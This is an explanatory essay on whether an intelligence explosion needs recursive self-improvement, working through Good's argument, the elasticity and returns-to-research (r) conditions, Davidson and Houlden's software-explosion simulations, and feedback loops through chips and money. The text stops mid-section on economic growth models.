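# Does an intelligence explosion require recursive self-improvement, and what would limit it?

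## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

An intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps speeding up because more capable AI makes further progress faster. Most accounts explain it by recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves AI, the improved AI improves the next one, and so on. But RSI may be neither necessary nor sufficient for an explosion. Chips and money also drive AI progress, and they might produce an explosion even if no AI system ever redesigns itself. And an AI that repeatedly redesigns itself might gain less each time, until it barely improves.

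### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The classic statement comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked alongside Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only two sentences for it. Spread out, they run:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
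2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good added that this first machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He was partly responding to B. V. Bowden, who had told British television viewers in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost. That guess assumes that intelligence beyond the human level is cheap, and the argument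 depends on a similar assumption at every later round.

Step 3 is fairly safe, though being better than humans at design is not quite the same as being able to improve on one's own design. Step 4 is more doubtful because it requires the design step to repeat and each round to be quicker than the last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes the repetition explicit by describing a first AI that creates a second, which creates a third. A better designer does more work per month, but it also starts from a better design, which may be harder to improve. Good's premises don't establish which effect is stronger.

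Some invented numbers show how the outcome depends on how much harder each doubling is than the last. Suppose each machine designs a successor that is twice as good and twice as fast at design, and the first design takes twelve months. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the second design takes nine months, the third a little under seven, and the tenth less than one. Even an endless series of designs would take no more than four years in total. If each doubling takes three times as much work, the second design takes eighteen months, the third twenty-seven, and the tenth about thirty-eight years. If each takes exactly twice as much work, every design takes twelve months. Steps 1 to 3 hold in all three cases, but only the first case is an explosion.

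In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) also objects to the growth assumptions. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but argues that these assumptions lack support, partly because they are so extreme. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would grow a thousandfold in twenty years. That is very fast, but it is still exponential growth, which means a constant percentage increase each year. The usual model of an explosion is hyperbolic, which means that the percentage itself rises and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. In the version Thorstad takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months. Such growth would have to continue over many orders of magnitude, but quantities that grow this way for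 a while often stop doing so. For example, a well-known model from 1960 extrapolated world population growth to an infinite population by 2026.

This does not refute Good, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term RSI, had already recast Good's paragraph as a question about growth rates, asking how much more ability a mind gains when it uses the ability it has to improve itself.

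### Three questions that run together

Much of the confusion comes from the vocabulary. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by the company that makes the Claude models, keeps the term RSI for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Other writers apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover most technologies since the dawn of humanity, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out. These economists largely put the term aside and define four others, here in paraphrase:

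| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Feedback loop | What a system puts out today goes back into it as an input tomorrow. |
| R&D automatability | AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers. |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities while outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, do not grow. |
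| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. |

With these ideas, we can ask separately whether AI helps build AI, whether it does so without humans, and whether progress then speeds up by itself.

AI already helps to develop AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists AI finding better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, writing code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. But showing that such a feedback loop exists doesn't establish much, because nearly every technology has one, including computers, which have helped to design other computers for decades.

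AI can do a large share of the work without doing all of it. Anthropic reports that humans still choose the problems, decide which results to trust and judge when an approach is a dead end, and that large gaps remain between Claude and skilled people in choosing goals. As Claude produced more code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit the speed of the whole. Cunningham and colleagues note that even where AI is able to do the research, companies could go on employing humans for it, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly.

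Even a laboratory staffed entirely by AI could find that each doubling takes three times as much work as the last. Every model would design the next, which is recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's strict sense, but progress would still slow down year after year. Cunningham and colleagues single out Good's sentence as an example of treating full automation as if it guaranteed acceleration.

Progress could also speed up by itself while humans stay in the loop, as long as each better model helps a fixed number of them get enough extra work done. Anthropic argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, since each researcher steers more and more work. That may be right, but the company's own trouble with code review is a reason to doubt it, because a fixed number of people can steer only so much work.

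"Intelligence explosion" has a loose sense as well as a strict one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the loose sense. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a summary by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, an explosion in this sense compresses years of AI progress into months or less. A burst that did this and then died away would meet this definition but not the economists' strict one, which requires growth to infinity. The strict sense is useful for the algebra, but the loose one is more useful for working out what may happen, since no physical quantity goes to infinity.

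### What AI progress is made of

Three inputs directly make a model more capable. They are training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), algorithms (the design of the neural network and the training method), and data. Researchers measure the quality of the algorithms by algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700.

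The simplest models multiply algorithmic efficiency by training compute, so making algorithms ten times more efficient raises capability as much as using ten times as many chips. This is probably not quite true, because some algorithmic improvements help only at large scale. Algorithmic progress is also hard to separate from progress in data. Statistics on algorithmic progress include gains from better filtering of training text, and the researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

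Human researchers develop better algorithms using experimental compute (for trying out ideas) and, increasingly, inference compute (for running the AI models that help with the research). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and that the rest went to experiments and to training that did not directly feed into a released model.

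Nearly all of these inputs have been growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, the world's stock of AI chips a little over threefold a year, and the staff of the leading companies two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Fast or even accelerating progress may only reflect these growing inputs, so it is not by itself a sign of self-sustaining acceleration. The test is whether progress would keep accelerating if the outside inputs stopped growing, and nobody has run that experiment.

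### Elasticity and the feedback condition

Economists measure how strongly an output responds to an input by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in the output when that input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. If a laboratory hires 1% more researchers, changes nothing else and gets 0.5% more improvements a year, the elasticity of improvements with respect to researchers is 0.5. If the elasticity stays at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the yearly improvements by the square root of two, about 1.4. For a relation of the form Y = X^a, the elasticity is the exponent a.

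Now let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, C for AI capabilities and Ȧ ("A-dot") for the amount that research adds to A in a year. In the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues, today's efficiency affects tomorrow's improvements by two routes. One is direct: past discoveries make new ones easier, or, if researchers have already taken the easy ones, harder. The other runs through the AI itself, since higher efficiency gives more capable AI and more capable AI finds more improvements. Along a route the elasticities multiply, and across routes they add. Writing ε(Y, X) for the elasticity of Y with respect to X, the total is

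E = ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A)

and everything depends on whether E is below or above 1, with human labour and compute fixed:

- E < 1: the growth rate of efficiency falls as efficiency rises, and progress fades.
- E = 1: the growth rate stays constant, which is ordinary exponential growth.
- E > 1: the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, and progress accelerates by itself.

The threshold is 1 rather than 0 because Ȧ is an absolute amount. When efficiency has doubled, research must add twice as much per year to keep the same percentage growth. If it adds only one and a half times as much, the yearly gain is larger than before, but percentage growth has slowed. Good's machines fit the same scheme. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the one before, E is about 1.4. If it takes twice as much, E is exactly 1, and if it takes three times as much, E is about 0.4.

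Some made-up values show how the two routes combine. Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 2%, and a 1% gain in capability raises the yearly improvements by 0.2%. Then E = 0.4 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8, and progress fades even though AI is contributing to it. If the AI becomes twice as useful to research, so that the 0.2 becomes 0.4, E rises to 1.2 and progress accelerates. This can happen while humans are still doing some of the research. Full automation might raise E, but it affects whether progress accelerates only through the elasticities.

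The condition shows whether progress will accelerate, but little about how quickly. If each doubling of Good's machines took 1.95 times the work of the last, every design would arrive 2.5% sooner than the one before. E would be above 1, but the series would still take forty years to finish. Elasticities can also change. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Once that process costs almost nothing, the total cost has nearly halved, and improving it further barely helps. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls unless AI learns to improve the other process too.

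The loop needs only the capabilities that help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore allow for a narrow acceleration, in which AI improves rapidly at well-defined optimisation, and perhaps at coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, while abilities that matter to the wider economy lag behind.

People who accept all of this still disagree about the numbers and about which loop matters. Some think AI systems that do research could drive an explosion on fixed hardware if the returns to research, r, are high enough, where r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Others think growth in chips and money could drive one without self-improving software. Those who follow the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" hold that computation matters more than ingenuity, and sceptics argue that each improvement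 is harder to find than the last. These groups disagree about whether better thinking can replace experiments, whether researchers can find better architectures with little compute, how close algorithms are to their limits, and how much AI has sped up AI research so far.

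## The view that AI researchers could drive an explosion on fixed hardware

A chip factory takes years to build, but a laboratory can run a better training method on the chips it already has. So people who expect a very fast intelligence explosion usually expect software to drive it. In a software intelligence explosion, accelerating progress comes entirely from better algorithms and data, while the stock of chips stays the same. In practice the stock would probably keep growing, so progress could accelerate even if better software alone were not enough.

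### Yudkowsky's argument from recursion

Yudkowsky argued that every earlier source of intelligence had worked on something other than itself. Natural selection shaped human brains, and human brains produced science and computers, but people had not used these to redesign the brain. An AI that rewrote its own code would improve its own ability to make further improvements. He expected this process either to stall quickly or to keep accelerating, because progress would stay steady only if each improvement were harder than the last by exactly the right amount.

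In 2013 he used an economic term, returns on cognitive reinvestment, for what a mind gains by improving itself. Much of his case rested on human evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have a similar design, and he saw no sign that each step between them required more selection pressure than the last. He also drew on chess programs and economic growth. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) quotes his conclusion that an explosion would last "months or years, or days or seconds".

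This evidence barely narrows down the speed, since a year is about thirty million times as long as a second. It is also indirect, because evolution shows that fairly small changes to an ape brain could produce a much better mind, but not how hard it is to improve on a mind already better than ours. More recent versions of the argument rely on measurements of how quickly researchers have improved software.

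### How the loop works

The most developed version of this view is in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. It supposes that AI can do every task in AI software research. Training a model takes far more calculation than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained the first such system could then run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimate that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands for the leading models of early 2025, and they expected it to reach many millions within a few years. These copies might not match millions of good researchers at first. If an AI needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies do only the work of a few thousand people. But the AIs would need less thinking time as software improved. Eth and Davidson guess that software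 efficiency, which they thought was doubling about every six months, might then double every month or two.

That would be very fast, but it would be an explosion only if the doublings went on getting shorter. To see when they do, let S be the level of software, measured by how much research the fixed stock of chips can do in a month. S doubles when the chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers, or when the researchers improve by an equally useful amount. Because the hardware is fixed, research effort per month is proportional to S. Now let F be all the research effort so far, by humans and AI together. The central assumption is that software grows as a power of this total:

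S ∝ F^r

Each time F doubles, S doubles r times. To double S once, F must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), which means that each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the AI researchers now do twice as much work per month. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the length of each doubling relative to the last:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and the doublings get shorter. If r is below 1, they get longer. Suppose the first doubling takes a month:

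| r | Work per doubling, relative to the last | Time per doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for an endless series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.35 | 53 months | No limit |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 months | No limit |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.79 | 4.4 months | 4.8 months |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.63 | 2.7 months | 2.7 months |

As with Good's machines, an endless series of doublings would take a finite time if each doubling were shorter than the last. In reality, r would fall towards zero as software approached its limits, so the doublings would eventually stop. Progress could still be dramatic for a while with r below 1. Forethought calculates that at r = 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. In its very rough comparison, this is similar to the current yearly gain in the capacity of leading systems from software, chips and spending combined. The thirtyfold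 improvement would come when AI could already do all AI research.

The same threshold appears in a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use it to study software. With I for research effort per year, it reads:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−β) × I^λ

Here θ is a constant, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software improves. λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time, and is below 1 if researchers working side by side duplicate each other's work. The returns to research are r = λ/β. Once AI does the research on fixed hardware, I is proportional to S, so the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λ − β). This rate rises with S only if λ > β, which means r > 1.

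This is the elasticity condition from the previous section in another form, since E = 1 + λ − β. If λ is 1, then β is 1/r and E = 2 − 1/r. In the version of Good's machines where each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, r is about 1.7 and E is about 1.4, as before.

Duplicated work doesn't change the threshold for a given r, but it slows the pace considerably. With λ below 1, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. Davidson and Houlden use a rule of this form but replace λ with a smaller exponent, p, because they also allow for research that depends on experiments as well as thinking. Their median p is 0.3. At r = 1.5, each doubling then takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes about fifteen times as long as the first. This is still an explosion on paper, but it takes about three times as long as it would under the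 simple formula.

### What past research suggests about r

Human researchers also build up cumulative effort, so economists can estimate r before AI takes over the work. If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In the United States, productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27. Erdil and colleagues got about 0.25 when they fitted the Jones model to the same data. With returns that low, progress at an AI laboratory would slow down quickly.

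Software seems to do better. The estimates below come from the same team's work. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises that work, and Forethought relies on it:

| Field | What improved | Measure of research effort | Central value of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | Computation needed for a given strength of play | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
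| Linear programming (optimising under constraints) | Efficiency of the solvers | Authors publishing in the field | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | Training compute needed for a given accuracy | Authors publishing in the field | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Training data needed for a given score | Authors publishing in the field | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | Efficiency of the solvers | Authors publishing in the field | 3.5 |

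Four of the five values are above 1, but none of the five differs from 1 by a statistically significant margin. The chess engine Stockfish has a detailed record of its improvements and the tests behind them. For each of the other four fields, the researchers had only one average growth rate of efficiency, so each estimate comes from updating a vague starting guess on a single data point. Epoch AI gives the most weight to the chess estimate and concludes that the data are consistent with a software explosion but not strong evidence for one.

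Some of the estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The loop requires AI researchers that are better or take less compute to run, whereas the image recognition figure measures the compute used in training and the reinforcement learning figure measures the amount of data. Stockfish is a closer match in this respect, and its r is below 1. But improving a chess program is a much narrower job than AI research, and there may be fewer ways to do it.

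Forethought adds two looser comparisons. Across algorithms in general, the median efficiency gain on large problems was 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Those rates would imply an r of around 4, though Forethought warns against relying on this estimate. In earlier work, Davidson estimated an r of about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for AI chips. These may be overestimates, but they show that an r well above 1 would not be unique to software.

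A harder problem is that estimates of r depend on how well research effort is measured. Erdil and colleagues found that American research effort and productivity had risen so closely together that 67 yearly observations held about as much information as three for separating λ from β. They could not even rule out that the measured effort had no effect on productivity. In software, researchers also had more computing power to experiment with every year. If the extra chips caused much of the progress, dividing efficiency gains by the number of researchers attributes too much of it to the researchers. The resulting r would be too high for a world in which the number of chips stops growing.

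### Adjusting the estimate for AI on fixed hardware

Both Forethought's report and the later paper try to correct for such differences. Forethought first raises its estimate to between 1 and 4, because the historical figures leave out improvements in capability and improvements made after a model's main training run. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. Davidson and Houlden go through the corrections one at a time:

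| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Count capability: doubling training efficiency also allows a better model, and is worth about two doublings of S | 2.8 |
| Add gains after the main training run, from fine-tuning, prompting and the software around the model | 4 |
| Hold compute for experiments constant | 3 |
| Allow for the fact that researchers can no longer pick the easy improvements at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
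| Allow for worsening returns by 2030, as software improves before full automation | 1.2 |

The cut from 3 to 1.7 comes from comparing two measurements of efficiency in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every nine months, while OpenAI, which tracked the compute needed to reach one fixed level of accuracy, found that it doubled every sixteen. Davidson and Houlden treat the gap as the part of progress that depended on larger hardware. The other steps involve more judgement. For the value of capability, experiments with small models suggest that a doubling of training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of S, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. They trust the experiments more and settle on 2. If they had used the experimental figure of 1.7 and changed nothing else, the final r would have been about 1.0, which is the threshold.

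The correction for experiments matters even more. Davidson and Houlden's median assumption gives thinking and compute equal weight in research. If experimental compute had grown as fast as the number of researchers, freezing it would halve r at that step and leave a final value of about 0.8. They cut r by only a quarter because the largest models have grown along with the supply of chips, so laboratories can't run many more full-scale experiments than they used to. That is reasonable if full-scale experiments matter most. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's summary of *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an estimate based on a laboratory's own inputs gives compute two-thirds of the weight, which cuts r to about a third of its value and puts it below 1. Whether r is above 1 therefore depends more on how far better thinking can make up for missing experiments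 than on the chess or image-recognition data.

Davidson and Houlden also make an estimate that leaves out capability and counts only how efficiently the AI runs. It puts r between 1 and 2, so the case for r above 1 doesn't depend entirely on putting a number on capability. But this estimate doesn't account for fixed hardware, and correcting for that would lower r.

### Simulating the explosion

Even if progress accelerates, the acceleration could be slow or end early. To estimate its size, Davidson and Houlden start from the day when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, but they don't assume 900 times as much progress, because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way and all share the same chips for experiments. In their simple economic model, having 30 times as many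 researchers speeds up software progress 2.8 times, and having them think 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5 times, for a combined speedup of about 15 times.

Surveys of AI researchers gave similar answers. When five researchers were asked directly, their estimates implied about ten times faster software progress. When they estimated each source of speed-up separately, the total was 28 times. The paper's median estimate is eight times, partly because weaker AI systems will have found some of the easy improvements by then.

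The simulation then follows software from one doubling to the next, with r falling by a fixed amount at each doubling until it reaches zero at an assumed ceiling. Davidson and Houlden don't know the right inputs, so they run the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges:

- The initial speed-up lies between 2 and 32 times the pace of 2020 to 2024.
- The starting value of r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
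- The ceiling lies 6 to 16 factors of ten above the starting efficiency. The authors call this a massive uncertainty.

The simulation uses log-uniform distributions, in which a value is as likely to fall between 2 and 4 as between 4 and 8. This gives r about a 58% chance of being above 1. The paper's statement that progress will "probably (~60%)" accelerate comes from this figure, so it restates the judgement about r that went into the simulation and isn't a separate finding.

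They report results in years of overall AI progress at recent rates, assuming that software has supplied half of that progress and compute the other half. A year in which AI advances by three years' worth is therefore a year with six years' worth of software progress. The probabilities are:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
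| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Roughly three years passed between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, and another three between ChatGPT and OpenAI's o3 model. Repeating such a jump within a year, starting from AI that already matches human researchers, would be a huge change. But the 60% estimate depends little on the feedback loop. Six years of software progress in one year takes an average speed-up of six, and about 60% of the paper's range for the initial speed-up is already above six. If r were exactly 1, so that progress never accelerated beyond the initial speed-up, the estimate would be about the same. The loop matters more over four months, where a constant speed would give only about 20% instead of 40%. Someone who doubts the estimate of r should therefore still expect something close to the main result if they accept that AI could suddenly make software progress eight times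 faster, but not if they think the initial speed-up would be twofold.

Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. They conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than three times faster than now and might be more than ten times faster, but wouldn't be thirty times faster without a major change in how AI works. That is slower than an explosion over days or weeks, which Bostrom found plausible. It is more dramatic than what Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect, since they doubt that a software explosion would continue beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency.

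Assuming fixed compute makes the forecast conservative, since real companies would keep buying chips. In a variant where AI assistance builds up over five years, starting with less advanced software, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%. Most of that increase probably comes from the variant's more favourable inputs, including a median r of 1.7.

### The time it takes to train each new model

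In the model so far, better software immediately makes the AI researchers more capable. In practice, a company may have to train a new AI system before it can use a better algorithm, and the main training run of a leading system can occupy large data centres for months. If every generation takes months to train and can design a successor only somewhat better than itself, the doublings can't keep getting shorter, whatever the value of r.

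Forethought replies that some improvements don't need a new model, such as better prompts, better software around the model and short rounds of fine-tuning. When a new model is needed, companies can use part of their efficiency gains to train it faster. Suppose training takes two months and researchers make it 30 times more efficient. They could use the whole gain to train a more capable model, or cut training to about 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for capability. Companies already choose how long to train by weighing the cost of chips against the value of finishing early, and finishing early would be worth much more if models went out of date within weeks.

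Faster training uses up efficiency gains that would otherwise go into capability. In Davidson and Houlden's model, each time the pace of software progress doubles, training runs must become half as long, which uses up one doubling of efficiency. By their rough median estimate, an accelerating loop needs five doublings of software efficiency to double its pace if retraining is ignored, and six if it is included.

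When they ran the simulation again with this rule, the chance of three years' progress in one rose from 56% to 57%, and the chance of ten years' progress rose from 17% to 19%. This obstacle probably raised the odds because it also makes slowdowns gentler. When progress slows, companies can go back to longer training runs and get more capable models from them.

This is a good answer to the claim that training time makes a software explosion impossible. It is less convincing about how fast such an explosion could go, because it assumes that companies can keep trading efficiency gains for shorter training runs at the same rate, however short the runs become. Forethought concedes that this assumption might fail, because the methods that don't need long training runs may not yield enough progress, and keeping r above 1 may depend on runs that don't get shorter.

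## The view that an explosion does not need self-improving software

An AI company can sell the work of its models, spend the money on chips and train a more capable model with methods it already has. The better model earns more, which pays for more chips. If this cycle speeds up as it repeats, AI progress could explode even if no AI ever improves an algorithm. Whether the cycle counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. Under the strictest definition, in which a system rewrites its own code or weights, an explosion fairly clearly doesn't require recursive self-improvement.

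### Why self-rewriting fits deep learning badly

Yudkowsky's early writing describes a "seed AI", a program that understands its own source code and can rewrite it while keeping its goals. For example, if the program invents a better algorithm for storing its memories, it can adopt it and use its improved memory to look for the next improvement. Each round requires little more than time to think, which is partly why a very sudden explosion seemed possible.

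Deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, works differently. A neural network's abilities lie in its weights, the numbers that training gradually adjusts to improve the network's outputs. The largest models have trillions of them. Programmers write the training procedure, but nobody writes the weights, and they don't divide neatly into parts, such as a memory, that someone could take out and replace. To improve its own weights by inspecting them, a model would have to understand something as complicated as itself and know which changes help. The usual way to find out which changes help is to train the network, which involves running it on examples and calculating how each weight affects the result. So more capable models come from training runs, which can cost from tens of millions to billions of dollars.

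A good reply is that the weights are like a compiled program, and an AI can get better ones by rewriting the code that produces them. That code is ordinary software that defines the network's architecture, collects the data, runs the training and controls how people use the finished model. An AI could edit any of it, or propose whole designs for a successor and have each one scored on a fixed set of tests. The improvement would then go into the next model instead of the one that found it, but Good's argument works just as well for a line of successors. A model can also gain abilities without any change to its weights by writing tools for itself. People, for example, are bad at solving large logic puzzles in their heads, but they have written programs that are very good at it.

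The reply shows that AI can improve AI under deep learning, but finding the improvements still takes a lot of compute. Testing a design for a leading model requires training something large, and a wide search requires doing so many times. This makes an explosion within days much less plausible and hardware more important. Even if each step in capability takes far more compute than the last, progress can speed up as long as the supply of compute grows fast enough.

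### Loops that run through chips

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought researchers Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish the software loop from two loops through which AI could increase the supply of computing power. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories and even mine the raw materials. More computing power helps even if the software never changes, because a company can train a larger model and run more copies of it.

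In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), the same three authors estimate the returns, r, for each loop and the chance that it would accelerate by itself:

| Loop | Main delay in each round | r | Chance that it accelerates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | Around 1 | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to make a stock of the new chips | Around 4, perhaps less | About 65% |
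| Chip production | Years to build new factories | Above 1 | About 80% |

They call this a rough research note, and the odds leave out regulation, conflict and anything else people might do to slow AI down.

For chip technology, the authors start from Davidson's earlier estimate of about 5 and cut it to 3 because thinking is only part of chip research. They then double it to 6, since better chips also allow more capable models, and lower it to 4 because researchers will already have found the easy improvements. Experts who think the current kind of chip is close to its physical limits would lower it further. Most of these steps are judgements, but 4 leaves far more room for error than the software estimate.

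The argument about chip production relies more on logic than on data. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots in the same time, which gives an r of 1. If the robots also help to improve robot technology, r rises above 1. Scarce minerals could lower r, although innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. The argument's weak point is its assumption that robots can do every job in the chip supply chain, because robotics has been one of the slower parts of AI. For that reason, the chip production loop is probably the last that could start, even though it looks the most likely to accelerate.

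The delays also keep growth from being as fast as r alone would suggest. With an r of 4, each doubling would take 0.59 times as long as the one before, according to the simple formula for software. If the first doubling took a year, the fifth would take about six weeks. Factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but making as many new chips as the world already has would take roughly a year, judging by how quickly Nvidia's AI sales were doubling. The later doublings could not happen on schedule unless AI also found ways to build factories much faster. The authors therefore expect an explosion that depends on hardware to be less sudden than one driven by software alone.

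When several loops run at once, their r values add up. To see why, suppose software S and hardware H each grow as a power of the same cumulative research effort F. The amount of research that AI can do is proportional to S × H, so

S × H ∝ F^(r_S) × F^(r_H) = F^(r_S + r_H)

A software loop with an r of 0.7 fades if it runs alone. If a chip technology loop with an r of only 0.5 is added, the total is 1.2 and progress accelerates. On this basis the authors put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and at about 90% for all three loops. The chances don't rise more with each added loop because the loops can fail for the same reasons. If extra compute stopped producing extra intelligence, both hardware loops would weaken, and if extra intelligence hardly helped research, all three loops would weaken.

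### Loops that run through money

A company can buy more chips without needing robots to make them. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, more capable AI raises economic output, and higher output pays for more compute and generates more data. "Output" can mean a country's GDP or a single AI company's revenue. They regard the company version of this loop as self-evidently under way, and think it could speed up AI progress before AI has much effect on the wider economy.

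The general condition for acceleration with such loops comes from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. Cunningham and colleagues restate it for AI as a sum of three terms. As before, A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the yearly improvement in it, C is capability and ε(Y, X) is the elasticity of Y with respect to X. From here on, Y stands for output, T for training compute, D for data, Z for experimental compute and K for the inference compute that runs AI researchers:

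- Core software loop: ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) ÷ (1 − ε(Ȧ, A))
- Indirect economic loops: ε(Y, C) × [ε(C, T) + ε(C, D)]
- Direct economic loops: ε(Y, C) × ε(C, A) × [ε(Ȧ, Z) + ε(Ȧ, K)] ÷ (1 − ε(Ȧ, A))

Progress accelerates if the terms for the core, indirect and direct loops add up to more than 1. In the core loop, better AI finds better algorithms. In the indirect loops, the money that AI earns buys training compute and data, which make the next model more capable even with the same algorithms. In the direct loops, the money buys compute for research, which leads to better algorithms. The condition assumes that investment in compute and data rises in proportion to output, and that neither past discoveries nor the indirect loops are strong enough to produce acceleration alone. If AI had no effect on output, the two economic terms would be zero, and the condition would be the same as E > 1 in the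 simpler model.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that 1% more efficiency or 1% more training compute raises capability by 1%, that extra data adds nothing, and that 1% more capability raises output by 0.2%. Suppose also that the yearly improvement in algorithms rises by 0.5% for each 1% rise in efficiency, 0.3% for capability, 0.5% for experimental compute and 0.25% for inference compute. Then:

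- Core software loop: 0.3 × 1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6
- Indirect economic loops: 0.2 × 1 = 0.2
- Direct economic loops: 0.2 × 1 × 0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 0.3

The three loops total 1.1, so a 1% gain in capability leads to a further gain of 1.1% through all of them combined. Growth therefore accelerates, although none of the loops would be enough alone.

If AI contributed nothing to research, the core term would be zero and inference compute would no longer help. With the other numbers unchanged, the total would be 0.4 and progress would fade. But if 1% more capability raised output by 0.6% instead of 0.2%, the indirect and direct terms would each be 0.6. The total would then be 1.2, and progress would accelerate even if humans did all the research.

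Whether 0.6 is plausible depends on whose output it describes. In this example, 0.6 means that a model trained with ten times the effective compute brings in about four times as much money. A young AI company might manage that for several years, but the world economy could not unless AI were already doing a large part of the world's work.

### Why growth models favour the economic route

If AI did reach that point, standard growth theory implies that the economic loop would be powerful. In models where research drives growth, doubling the number of workers and machines doubles output even without new ideas, since a second factory with a second workforce makes as much as the first. The larger economy also produces more ideas, which every factory can use at once, so output more than doubles. Growth normally stays moderate because nobody can turn extra output directly into extra people. *Explosive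 growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that if AI could replace human workers, people could invest output in more labour as they now invest it in more machines, and growth in these models would generally become explosive.

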